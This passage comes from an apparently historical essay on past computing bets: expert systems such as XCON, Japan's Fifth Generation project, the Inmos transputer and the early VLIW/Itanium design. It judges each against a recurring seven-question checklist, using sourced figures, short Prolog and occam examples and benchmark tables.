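A more common explanation is brittleness, meaning that expert systems failed badly on cases slightly outside their rules. A human specialist usually notices when a case is strange, but Jerry, the former XCON worker, recalled later systems for diagnosing network faults that gave absurd answers because they "didn't know what they didn't know". Bobrow and colleagues had pointed to the cause in 1986. MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases but had no model of how a disease produces symptoms, so it had no other way to reason about cases its rules didn't cover.

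*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) holds that the difficulty of getting knowledge from specialists in the first place limited the whole programme, because they often could not put into words what they knew. McDermott met this problem on two parts of the XCON task. The specialists swore that they had told him everything relevant, but they were wrong.

Gill's results count against brittleness as the main reason companies dropped working systems, but they are much less informative about systems that were never finished. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes examples of both from Nokia's research centre. A tool for designing radio circuits was to include rules from experienced engineers. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem, and only the tool's graphical interface survived.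 Another program configured several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges, and Nokia stopped using it when that business shrank, although the technique still worked.

The evidence on how widely companies used expert systems is also mixed. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 in use and called them "indispensable tools for effective management". However, it counted them from publications, and companies tend to publish their successes but rarely announce that they have switched a system off. A system described in 1988 could have been gone by 1993. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed organizations in the United Kingdom and found that they made very little use of the technology. The 440 systems are good evidence that the technique worked in many trades, but not that it was becoming a standard tool.

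### The companies, and what outlived them

XCON's success made expert systems look commercially viable. Polit recalled that around 1982 the popular press began covering AI, and Japan's Fifth Generation project added to American companies' interest. The best-known suppliers were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group. According to Gill, the industry expected a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size.

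*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis based partly on industry interviews, explains what went wrong for the suppliers of expert systems. They meant to sell software, which costs almost nothing to copy. But their customers could not write the rules without help, so the suppliers had to send consultants, and their income could grow only as fast as their staff. Most of the products also used Lisp, a programming language popular in AI laboratories, and often needed special computers to run it. Corporate computing departments used other languages and had trouble connecting Lisp programs to their databases. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut the research spending that many suppliers depended on.

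In Software Memories, an analyst who had helped Teknowledge raise money recalls that the company's standard demonstration at the time was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. When asked for something more serious, the company said it did not have the resources. The analyst later regretted not taking this as a warning about how hard the technology was to use.

The inference engine survived under another name. Neuron Data, whose software Mary Kay had used, eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the American credit-scoring company, and its product became a "rules engine". Banks and insurers still use these engines for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. XCON's task also became a product category. Datamation's *Configuring success* reported industry estimates of a $200 million market for configuration software, growing to $600 million in 2000.

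These uses avoid much of the difficulty of getting knowledge out of specialists. A bank sets its own lending policy and has already written it down. One of Nokia's longest-lived systems, for example, assessed farm loans for a Finnish bank using a few thousand rules, taken mostly from existing documents. Nobody had to guess what the rules should be, but they were still difficult to maintain.

### The seven questions in 1986

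| Question | Answer in 1986 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | Yes | XCON configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, and The Computer Museum put the number of systems in industry at several hundred |
| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | For XCON, yes | Digital's figures came from customers' orders, but MYCIN's came from ten test cases |
| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Yes, on some tasks | XCON succeeded where three conventional programs had failed |
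| Does each further use cost less than the last? | No | Every new subject needed new interviews and new rules, and then its own upkeep |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | Only with difficulty | Lisp products connected poorly to companies' existing programs and databases |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | Yes | Schlumberger had built one for oil exploration, and Xerox was testing one for designing copiers |
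| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Both | Digital supported XCON, while suppliers relied heavily on government money |

Expert systems do better on this list than relational databases did in 1979, especially on real use, but they still faded. The clearest warning was in the answer to the fourth question. A new query to a relational database took a few lines. A new expert system could reuse the inference engine, but it needed its own knowledge base, which took much more work to build than the engine.

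As early as 1984, Polit described upkeep as probably the largest cost. A sensible observer could still have discounted this, because XCON repaid its upkeep many times over. Digital could spread the cost across tens of thousands of orders, and mistakes in them were expensive. Few companies had a task like that. But according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could use to judge the technology's value.

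## Japan's Fifth Generation project: a plan that met many of its own targets

Japan's Fifth Generation project began with a forecast of what society would need from computers ten years later, whereas Digital had built XCON to deal with orders it already had. In 1979 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which promoted and guided Japanese industry, had a committee of academics, engineers and officials start planning a computer for the 1990s. Earlier generations had been defined by their components, from vacuum tubes to transistors to successive kinds of chip, but the fifth was meant to differ in how it worked.

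In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the committee expected the machines to be in wide use in the 1990s. People would speak to them in everyday language, and the machines would translate between languages and write programs from a plain description. They would also raise productivity in farming and fishing and help the country cope with an ageing population.

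The engineering goal was much narrower. The plan called for a prototype with a thousand processors that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, according to an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

MITI launched the project in 1982 and set up a Tokyo laboratory for it, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), with Kazuhiro Fuchi in charge of research. Computer manufacturers lent ICOT engineers, usually for three years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Michard (1992) reported that ICOT grew from about 40 researchers at the start to about 200 by the end, including foreign visitors.

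### Programs made of facts and rules

ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer answers questions by reasoning from them. The best-known logic programming language is Prolog, which researchers in France and Britain developed in the 1970s. This Prolog program describes part of the small company used earlier to explain databases:

```
manages(ana, ben).
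manages(ben, dev).
above(X, Z) :- manages(X, Y), manages(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule that X is two levels above Z if X manages some person Y, and Y manages Z. Someone can now ask `above(ana, Who)`. Prolog matches the question to the rule, finds that Ana manages Ben, then that Ben manages Dev, and returns "dev". Someone can also use the same three lines to ask the reverse question, who is two levels above Dev.

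Each of those matching steps is a logical inference, so the question took three. The speed of a Prolog system is the number of inferences it makes per second, or LIPS. Engineers usually measured it with a tiny program called naive reverse, which turns a list back to front in a deliberately wasteful way. A list of *n* items takes

$$\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

inferences, so the usual list of 30 takes 496. SICS's *Benchmarks for Quintus Prolog* gives speeds for much later computers on the same test. It is easy to run and compare, but nobody buys a computer to reverse short lists.

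Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* put the best Prolog speed at the time of the announcement at 40,000 LIPS. Even the lower end of ICOT's target was 2,500 times as fast, far beyond what one processor could offer. Many processors might reach it together, and logic programming seemed a good way to divide the work among them, because a set of rules leaves the order of steps partly open, while a conventional program specifies it. If Ana managed a hundred people, a hundred processors could each look up one person's staff at the same time. The planners therefore hoped that a single technique would serve both reasoning and parallel computing.

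### What ICOT built

The first machines had one processor each. Van Roy's history of Prolog systems, *1983–1993* (1993), dates the first Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI) to December 1983. Its main advantage was its 80 megabytes of memory, which was huge for the time. Faster models followed in 1986 and 1990, and Mitsubishi sold them in Japan. Manufacturers shipped more than 800 PSI machines in all, but the most common model, the PSI-II, went mainly to ICOT.

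The parallel machines were harder, partly because the parts of a Prolog program had no good way to coordinate while running at the same time. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT designed a simpler language, GHC, which became the core of the project's own language, KL1. When several rules could apply, a KL1 program commits to one and never goes back to try the others. This suits many processors working together, but it loses Prolog's automatic search, so a programmer who wanted to find everyone two levels below Ana would have to write the search by hand.

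KL1 programmers also had to organize the parallel work themselves. Warren considered this perhaps the most important mistake, because it heavily burdened the project's main intended users, people writing complicated reasoning programs. He was not neutral, since his group at Bristol was developing a rival system that found the parallelism automatically. But the planners had chosen logic partly to avoid such work, and the project lost that benefit when it left Prolog.

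ICOT then wrote a complete operating system, PIMOS, in KL1 and had five models of parallel inference machine built. The largest had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

| Aim in 1981 | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Between 100 million and 250 million, depending on the source |
| About 1,000 processors | 512 in the largest machine |
| A logic language linking hardware and software | KL1, with an operating system written in it |
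| Conversation in everyday language | Research programs only |
| Wide use in the 1990s | Demonstrations |

Warren put the machine's speed at more than 100 million LIPS, while ICOT's leaflet *What is PIM?* gives about 250 million for 512 processors. The leaflet's figure apparently comes from multiplying one processor's speed on a simple list operation by 512, which leaves out the time processors spend waiting for one another. A KL1 inference also did somewhat less work than a Prolog inference. Even with these caveats, the machine reached the lower end of its target, and it is a good answer to Bell's 1985 complaint that nobody had made more than a few processors work well together.

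### The same programs on ordinary workstations

ICOT's machines had to compete with general-purpose workstations, which were improving quickly. Van Roy compared the speed of Prolog systems on five small programs, with a 1977 system on a DEC-10 computer set at 1. The PSI-III figure below is based on Van Roy's estimate that the machine was two to three times as fast as the PSI-II.

| System | Approximate date | Relative speed |
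|---|---|---|
| PSI-II, ICOT's special machine | 1986 | 16 |
| Quintus Prolog on a Sun 3/60 workstation | 1987 | 4 |
| PSI-III, ICOT's special machine | 1990 | 32 to 48 |
| Quintus Prolog on a SPARCstation 1+ | 1990 | 12 |
| Aquarius Prolog on a SPARCstation 1+ | 1991 | 29 |
| Parma, a research compiler, on a MIPS workstation | 1990 | 140 |

In 1987 the special-purpose machine was about four times as fast as an ordinary workstation. By about 1990 an ordinary workstation with the best research compiler was roughly three to four times as fast as ICOT's newest sequential machine, the PSI-III. Customers could not yet buy that compiler, and the commercial Quintus system was still much slower than the PSI-III. These comparisons used small programs, and Van Roy warned that such results do not carry over to large ones.

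Faster chips explain only part of the change. On the same SPARCstation, Aquarius ran the tests about 2.4 times as fast as Quintus because it analysed each program more thoroughly before running it. Van Roy helped write Aquarius, but Parma, which other people wrote, did even better. On the list-reversing test, Aquarius reached 1.1 million logical inferences per second in February 1991. A single processor in ICOT's parallel machine ran at 300,000 to 600,000 logical inferences per second, although it ran a different language.

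Special circuits offered only a modest advantage. Researchers at Berkeley found that the Prolog features of their own chip made programs 1.7 times as fast. Ordinary processors that double in speed every 18 months would make up that difference in about 14 months.

### The 1992 evaluations

In June 1992 ICOT invited researchers from abroad to Tokyo to assess the project. Most had cooperated with it, and ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) listed thanking them as one of the meeting's purposes. Shapiro (1992), whose own programming language had influenced KL1, called the speakers the "Logic Programming Mafia". One after another, they praised the project and urged the MITI officials in the room to keep ICOT open.

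Their written reports nevertheless disagree, mainly about what should count as success. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project an "outstanding success" as science. He conceded that it would be "a total failure" if judged by economic impact, but thought it far too early to judge basic research that way. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, admired the planning and the way Japan organized its researchers, but admitted that some hopes for speech processing had been too high. Tick (1992), who had spent a year at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that the neglected achievement was a generation of well-trained computer scientists.

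In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire wrote of never having believed in the grand social vision but having expected "actual use" of some of the technology by the end. There was little, even among the Japanese manufacturers that had supplied the engineers. Shapiro thought ICOT's applications had shown its approach to be practical, but not better than the alternatives. Shapiro also thought the people who needed the applications should have developed them, rather than ICOT in "an artificial setup".

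These two criticisms carry more weight than the praise because the critics had worked on logic programming for years and wanted it to succeed. Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems who had warned in a 1983 book that Japan might overtake the United States, reached a similar conclusion with Howard Shrobe in 1993. Applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the manufacturers became disenchanted. ICOT had built much of what it specified, but hardly anyone outside the project had a reason to use it.

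Anyone curious about the software also had trouble running it. MITI decided in 1992 to give it away, but large KL1 programs ran properly only on ICOT's own machines. A two-year follow-on project moved KL1 to ordinary Unix workstations. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) compared the two versions, but by then the main project was over.

### Was it only basic research?

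Defenders of the project usually say that critics judged it by the wrong standard. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that the project succeeded at what the government was paying for, which was basic research that would benefit the whole world, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive.

Some evidence from the time supports them. The 1981 plan described contributing to international research as Japan's duty. When Creative Computing (1984) asked about spin-offs, Fuchi replied that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project. ICOT also published its results and welcomed foreign visitors throughout.

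But "never the goal" is an overstatement, because JIPDEC's report said that the project would help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country "bargaining power". It also listed meeting international competition among the jobs of 1990s computers. The project's organization also looked more like product development than basic research. Warren criticized its fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables, which left little room to change direction.

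The project's stated aims also changed. When ICOT showed a 16-processor machine in the United States, Fuchi said the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming, not language comprehension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The change was a sensible response to what the researchers had learned, but it also means the project met many of its targets partly because its leaders had stopped pursuing the most difficult ones.

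### Money from frightened rivals

The project had its quickest effect abroad. Treleaven recalled that foreign government delegations left the conference on the Japanese plan believing that Japan organized industrial research better and might come to lead the world in computers. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and the European Commission with ESPRIT, both of which paid companies and universities to do research together. In the United States, according to a 1992 New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, a group of companies formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines, including tanks that could steer themselves.

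The fear had some basis in trade. *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, a chapter of a 1985 report to the US Congress, shows American computer imports from Japan rising 88% in a year, to $729 million in 1982. But the United States sold Japan slightly more computers than it bought, $777 million worth. These imports were conventional equipment, so they didn't show whether customers wanted machines that reasoned.

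Foreign governments spent this money in response to a plan, and they would have had the same reason to worry if the plan had been unworkable. They also spent it on their own researchers, not on Japanese machines. The spending therefore did not show that the technology was working, though an observer in 1985 could easily have thought it did. Such funding can even make a field's results look independently confirmed. Warren judged ICOT a success partly because its results matched those of MCC and two European institutes, but all three had been created largely in response to ICOT.

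### The seven questions in 1985

By 1985 ICOT had finished its first three-year stage. The PSI was running, and the large parallel machine was still years away.

| Question | Answer in 1985 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | No | ICOT had designed the PSI as a tool for its own research |
| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | No | LIPS usually came from reversing a short list |
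| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Unclear | The PSI had a large memory, but Quintus began shipping Prolog for ordinary computers that year |
| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Unknown | There were no working applications to repeat |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | No | The PSI had its own language and operating system |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | Of Prolog, yes | A Hungarian Prolog had been on sale since 1982, but nobody had the planned parallel machine |
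| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Sponsors | MITI covered the research budget |

Sponsors had also paid for most of the work on relational databases by 1979, so dependence on sponsors alone was no reason to write the project off. But Pratt & Whitney was keeping its own engine records in System R and could complain when something did not work. ICOT had no such user, and its own engineers built the machines, wrote the programs and chose the tests.

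That was not surprising three years into a ten-year project, and Fuchi had said not to expect early benefits. The schedule, publicly available in 1985, was more worrying. It provided for basic technologies, then subsystems, then a complete prototype. No stage put the machine in the hands of customers, so the first real test of demand would come only after the money had run out.

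## The transputer: a chip built for parallel computing

In 1985, the British company Inmos began volume production of the transputer, a chip for parallel computing that combined a microprocessor, memory and four serial links. An engineer could use one alone to run a disk drive or wire hundreds together into a larger machine.

Most computers of the time joined their parts with a bus, a shared set of wires. According to McLean and Rowland (1985) in *The Inmos Saga*, a bus does not suit large numbers of processors because they would spend more time managing the traffic than calculating. Each transputer link ran directly to one other chip, so adding chips to a machine also added wiring to carry their messages. The first 32-bit model, the T414, had only 2 kilobytes of memory on the chip, according to *Architecture of the T414*, but it could also use ordinary memory chips without extra circuitry.

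### Two processes and a channel

The design followed a theory that Tony Hoare, a computer scientist at Oxford, published in 1978 as "Communicating Sequential Processes". In it, a program consists of separate processes that interact only by exchanging messages. A process that is ready to send waits until the receiving process is ready, and vice versa.

Hoare advised Inmos, and David May, the transputer's architect, was a follower of his. McLean and Rowland report that another designer, Robert Milne, wanted a chip tailored to Ada, the American military's new programming language. Hoare thought Ada was so complicated that nobody could be sure a program had been translated correctly. Iann Barron, a founder of Inmos, sided with May. He and May spent a week in a hotel with Hoare and came back with the specification for occam, a much simpler language.

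In this occam program, one process measures a temperature and another displays it:

```
CHAN OF INT reading :
PAR
  INT t :
  SEQ
    measure(t)
    reading ! t
  INT x :
  SEQ
    reading ? x
    display(x)
```

`PAR` runs the two processes at the same time, and `SEQ` runs the steps within each one in order. The first process sends its temperature over the channel `reading` with `!`, and the second receives it with `?`. They share no variables, so neither can overwrite the other's data.

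Suppose the second process reaches its `?` first. If both processes are on one chip, the channel is a single word of memory. As Liu (2023) explains in *Analysis and Simulation of the Transputer Microprocessor*, the second process finds the word empty, leaves its own address there and stops, and the processor runs other processes. When the first process reaches its `!`, it finds the address, delivers the temperature and puts the waiting process back in the queue. If the processes are on different chips, the link hardware transfers the temperature while both wait.

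The program's text is the same in both cases. The transputer had built-in instructions for sending and receiving messages and for switching between processes, which an operating system usually handles. In *Inmos and the Transputer* (1998), a talk about the company's history, Barron said a switch took about three basic instructions. Programmers still had to divide the work into processes and decide which chip would run each one, and a badly written program could stop forever with two processes waiting for each other.

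### From state company to SGS-Thomson

Barron and two Americans, Richard Petritz and Paul Schroeder, founded Inmos in 1978 with a promise of £50 million from the National Enterprise Board, which invested in industry for the British government. The company would sell memory chips first, because a new microprocessor took about five years to develop.

Barron recalled that Margaret Thatcher's government, which took office in 1979, held back the second £25 million for about 18 months. The government later put in another £15 million, and in 1984 it sold Inmos to Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music group, for £125 million. The money went to the Treasury, although Inmos had planned to raise new capital that year. Faults in Inmos's memory chips then forced cuts, and the company lost half of the transputer design team. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson, a French-Italian chip maker.

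The transputer was nevertheless fast. The T800, which Inmos introduced in 1987, added hardware for floating-point arithmetic, the kind used in most scientific calculations. *Lies, damned lies and benchmarks*, an Inmos technical note from January 1988, compares the T800 with rival chips on Whetstone, a test that imitates scientific programs. The scores are in thousands of Whetstone instructions per second, and "single" and "double" refer to the precision of the arithmetic.

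| Processor | Introduced | Clock speed | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inmos T414 | 1985 | 20 MHz | 704 | 161 |
| Inmos T800 | 1987 | 20 MHz | 4,548 | 2,932 |
| Intel 386 with 387 arithmetic chip | 1985 (387 in 1987) | 20 MHz | 1,860 | 1,730 |
| Motorola 68020 with 68881 arithmetic chip | 1984 | 16 MHz | 860 | 790 |

The T800 was 2.4 times as fast as Intel's pair of chips in single precision and 1.7 times as fast in double precision. Inmos ran the transputer tests itself, but it was unusually frank in its note, warning that small test programs make chips with on-chip memory look faster than they are. It also called Dhrystone, another popular test, "essentially useless" even though transputers scored well on it.

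### The T9000

Inmos announced the details of the T800's successor, the T9000, in April 1991, before it had a working chip. Woolnough's *Transputer pumped up* (1991) reported what Inmos promised. Gwennap's *T9000 Transputer Begins Sampling* (1993) and SGS-Thomson's datasheet *IMS T9000* (1995) show what customers got.

| | Promised in 1991 | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Early 1992 | First samples in March 1993 |
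| Clock speed | 50 MHz | 20 MHz for the samples, and still 20 MHz in the 1995 datasheet |
| Peak speed | 200 million instructions per second | 120 million |
| Existing transputer programs | Would run unchanged | Needed recompiling |

The datasheet also has four pages of known faults, including a division instruction that occasionally gave a wrong answer.

Even the promised speed was less impressive than it sounded, because each transputer instruction did little work. In one of Gwennap's examples, the T9000 needed eight instructions for a job that took a typical rival three. In a Dhrystone simulation, a 50 MHz T9000 scored 36, compared with 100 for Intel's Pentium, a chip of similar complexity. At 20 MHz, the T9000 would have scored about 14 if its score fell in proportion to its clock speed.

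### Testing the explanations

Barron put much of the blame on missing compilers. Inmos had no money to develop them properly, so it tried and failed to produce three cheaply from one piece of code. Woolnough confirms that Inmos at first supported only occam. By 1991, customers could also use C and Fortran. Gwennap reports that about a million transputers were in use by 1993, a quarter of them shipped in 1992. The lack of familiar languages probably slowed the chip's early sales, but it cannot explain why customers left after Inmos had added them.

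EEJournal's *A Parallel World*, a recollection by someone who worked on the transputer's launch, describes people comparing the chip with Intel and Motorola processors and asking where its operating system, drivers and support chips were. These gaps were serious for anyone building a desktop computer but mattered less in embedded systems (computers inside other equipment), where the transputer could switch between tasks without an operating system. Inmos' 1993 press release *The T9000 Transputer* puts embedded systems at 80% of transputer sales.

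The chip did best in this market. Engineers used it in satellite-navigation receivers, disk controllers and image-processing equipment, and Stratton lists office telephone exchanges among its traditional markets. EEJournal says most laser printers used a transputer at one stage, but this is hard to reconcile with sales figures in Microprocessor Report. Intel shipped 4.6 million of its i960 processors in 1993, and well over half went into Hewlett-Packard's printers and terminals. Inmos had expected to ship 500,000 transputers that year, but an analyst put combined shipments of the transputer and several smaller rivals at 475,000.

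The evidence for a weak American market is good, because Woolnough and Gwennap both reported it and neither had a stake in Inmos. EEJournal attributes part of the problem to American sales staff who knew how to sell memory but did not really understand the transputer.

Unstable ownership did more damage, though Barron and his former colleagues had an obvious reason to blame the owners. Barron said the transputer received almost no new design work between about 1985 and 1989, apart from the T800's arithmetic unit. SGS-Thomson then provided money, but the T9000 was still late. Gwennap gave technical reasons for the delay. Transputer instructions varied in length, which made it difficult to handle eight at once, and the circuits that detected conflicts between them helped push the chip from a planned 2.2 million transistors to 3.3 million. Inmos's owners help explain the project's late start,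 but these design problems also delayed its completion.

The delay was so damaging because ordinary processors were improving quickly. If they doubled in speed every 18 months, the T800's 2.4-fold lead would have lasted about two years, but the first T9000 samples came six years after the T800. Parsytec, a German company that built parallel computers from transputers, gave up waiting and switched to PowerPC processors. Tech Monitor reported that Parsytec's new machines still used older transputers for communication but did most of their arithmetic on the PowerPC chips. Parsys, a London manufacturer, later switched to Digital's Alpha processor.

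These companies are the best test of the explanations, because they already knew occam, had transputer software and needed no American sales force. They left because they could not get a fast enough processor. Better funding might have helped Inmos keep up, so the effects of ownership and competition are hard to separate. SGS-Thomson ended the T9000 first and had announced the end of the whole transputer line by Barron's talk in 1998.

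### An American company with different problems

Thinking Machines, founded in Massachusetts in 1983, had advantages that Inmos lacked. It was in the United States, and DARPA helped fund its work and bought its computers. Its Connection Machine used up to 65,536 very simple processors. The Christian Science Monitor (1990) reported that customers had more than 50 machines and that sales were growing by half each year.

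By 1994 Thinking Machines had filed for bankruptcy protection. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) blames the company's own mistakes and rejects the usual explanation, which was a fall in research funding when the cold war ended. *1995 Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives* (Bell, 1996) argues that government subsidies had left companies like Thinking Machines less able to compete for ordinary customers.

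Thinking Machines had the same technical problem as Inmos. According to *connection machine*, a history of its computers, Thinking Machines stopped designing its own processors because commercial ones were gaining speed much faster. Its next model, the CM-5, used standard microprocessors, but larger companies could buy these too, and Thinking Machines still failed. Kendall Square Research, another American maker of highly parallel computers, also filed for bankruptcy protection.

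Inmos's owners and its trouble in America were particular to it, but other companies also faced pressure from commodity processors. Demand for parallel computing continued. Bell describes an order from Sandia, an American government laboratory, for a $45.6 million machine with 9,072 Intel processors of a type sold for personal computers. The approach of using many processors together lasted, but most builders no longer wanted a processor designed specially for it.

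### Descendants

The transputer's communication system lasted longer than its processor. *Application of T9000 to CPLEAR*, a report by physicists testing the chip at CERN, found its computing speed below the design goals but described its links as showing "considerable promise". The link technology became part of an international standard, IEEE 1355. The European Space Agency later developed it into SpaceWire, which carries data inside many spacecraft.

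SGS-Thomson used the transputer's design in its ST20 processors for television set-top boxes and satellite navigation. May co-founded XMOS, whose low-cost chips for controlling equipment continue the transputer idea, according to The Register's *David May, parallel processing pioneer*. Programmers also still use Hoare's channels. Liu says occam inspired Google's Go, among other languages, although Go's designers trace its channels to Hoare through a different line of languages.

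Simon Knowles, a former Inmos engineer, co-founded the AI chip company Graphcore in Bristol in 2016. Its processor resembles many transputers on one chip, with more than a thousand cores that each have their own memory and exchange messages. Graphcore raised about $700 million but sold few chips, partly because AI developers had already written their software for Nvidia's graphics processors. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in. Inmos had faced a similar problem in 1985, when engineers could admire the transputer's design but had to give up their existing tools to use it.

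### The seven questions in 1987

| Question | Answer in 1987 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | Beginning to | The chip was in volume production, but many of its keenest users were university researchers |
| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | No | Inmos relied on small test programs |
| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Yes | The T800 was over six times as fast as the T414 at single-precision arithmetic and had overtaken Intel's 386 |
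| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Partly | Adding chips was easy, but someone had to divide each new program into processes |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | No | It could not run programs compiled for other processors, and support for familiar languages was poor |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | No | An American company had offered to make it under licence, but Barron put off a deal in the hope of better terms |
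| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Both | Inmos sold its chips, but public money had paid for much of the development |

The answer to the third question was misleading because it described one new chip, not the company's ability to produce the next. Barron knew that Intel and Motorola each had two design teams, and that each team took about four years to develop a processor, so each company released a new generation every two years. Inmos had lost half of its transputer designers, and its owner had little money to replace them. Anyone who knew about those cuts in 1987 had good reason to doubt that the T800's lead would last.

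## VLIW processors and Itanium

Unlike Inmos, Intel had plenty of money, several design teams and the most widely used line of processors in the world. In June 1994 it announced plans to develop a new kind of processor with Hewlett-Packard (HP), a large American computer maker. They called the result Itanium and expected it to take over the market for powerful computers. It reached customers in 2001, and Intel shipped the last one in 2021, but it never came close to replacing Intel's older x86 chips.

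Itanium grew out of VLIW ("very long instruction word") processors. A VLIW processor, like a group of transputers, gains speed by doing several things at once. Transputer programmers had to divide each program into processes, but a VLIW compiler looks for independent steps in an ordinary program. *EPIC* (Schlansker and Rau, 2000), a report by two HP researchers whose work led to Itanium, stressed this advantage because customers had billions of dollars invested in existing programs.

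### One instruction, several operations

A processor contains several units that can work at the same time, such as one for arithmetic and others for moving data to and from memory. A VLIW instruction has a slot for each unit, and all the operations in one instruction start in the same clock cycle. The compiler assigns operations to slots and sets their order before the program runs, which is called static scheduling.

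A superscalar processor, the conventional kind, receives a plain list of instructions, and its circuits determine which ones are independent. Most fast superscalar processors also use out-of-order execution, which means they start a later instruction while an earlier one waits for data.

Suppose a program loads two numbers, X and Y, does three steps of arithmetic on each, and stores the results. Each step needs the result of the previous one. The processor can start two memory operations and one arithmetic step per cycle. Each arithmetic step takes one cycle, and a number is normally ready two cycles after its load starts. The compiler has scheduled the work on X first.

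| Cycle | VLIW, both numbers on time | VLIW, X four cycles late | Out-of-order, X four cycles late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load X, load Y | Load X, load Y | Load X, load Y |
| 2 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | X step 1 | Wait | Y step 1 |
| 4 | X step 2 | Wait | Y step 2 |
| 5 | X step 3 | Wait | Y step 3 |
| 6 | Store X, Y step 1 | Wait | Store Y |
| 7 | Y step 2 | X step 1 | X step 1 |
| 8 | Y step 3 | X step 2 | X step 2 |
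| 9 | Store Y | X step 3 | X step 3 |
| 10 | | Store X, Y step 1 | Store X |
| 11 | | Y step 2 | |
| 12 | | Y step 3 | |
| 13 | | Store Y | |

When both numbers arrive on time, the plan takes nine cycles, and an out-of-order processor could not finish sooner. When X is late, the VLIW processor stops, even though Y is ready, and loses four cycles. The out-of-order processor works on Y while it waits and loses only one.

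The compiler could have put Y first. A late X would then add one cycle, but a late Y would add four. The compiler has to choose the order in advance, but the same load may be fast one time and slow the next, because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a load takes far longer if its data is not there. Out-of-order hardware also has to stop when it runs out of independent instructions nearby.

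Schlansker and Rau listed unpredictable loads among the things a compiler cannot know, along with which way a program will branch and whether two memory references point to the same location. They also noted that VLIW programs can be large. For example, the first plan in the table needs nine instructions with three slots each, and 17 of the 27 slots are empty.

### Trace scheduling and Multiflow

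Ordinary programs branch every few instructions, which leaves a compiler little to rearrange between one branch and the next. Josh Fisher, an American computer scientist, found a way around this in the late 1970s. Fisher's method, trace scheduling, has three steps:

1. The compiler picks the path that the program will probably take through a series of branches.
2. It schedules the whole path as if the branches were not there, moving operations past them where this saves time.
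3. It adds extra code to repair the results whenever the program leaves the expected path.

How well this works depends on how predictable the branches are. If each branch goes the expected way with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of following a path through *n* branches to its end is

$$p^{\,n}$$

If a compiler predicts each branch correctly 99% of the time, it has a 95% chance of predicting five independent branches correctly. If it is right only 80% of the time, that chance falls to 33%. Scientific programs spend most of their time in long loops, where nearly every branch goes the same way, but branches in a business program often depend on the customer's data, which makes them harder to predict.

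In 1984 Fisher cofounded Multiflow to build VLIW computers for scientists and engineers. It sold about 125 machines and closed in 1990. Cydrome, where Rau and Schlansker worked on a similar computer, closed in 1988. According to their report, these machines had two weaknesses. The machines were specialized for numerical work, and a program compiled for one model might not run on the next. In the example above, a new model whose loads took three cycles instead of two would disrupt the compiler's whole plan.

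The idea predates both American companies. According to Abort Retry Fail, a history of computing companies, Mikhail Kartsev designed a Soviet computer in 1966 that could carry out 32 instructions per cycle. It never went into production, but a successor was in use by 1973 for missile warning. Fisher did not know of this work, which was secret.

### HP's wager on simpler hardware

HP hired Rau, Schlansker and Fisher. Rau and Schlansker began their research there in 1989, expecting that a highly parallel processor would fit on one chip by about 1998. This forecast was correct. They also expected superscalar processors to become so complicated that this would limit their clock speeds, in which case a chip that left the scheduling to a compiler would outperform them.

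Their approach, later named EPIC ("explicitly parallel instruction computing"), addressed several of VLIW's known weaknesses. Smotherman's *Historical background for EPIC instruction set architectures* describes Itanium's format, in which three 41-bit instructions share a 128-bit bundle and the remaining five bits mark which instructions are independent, including across bundles. A later chip with more execution units could therefore run more bundles at once without recompiling the program.

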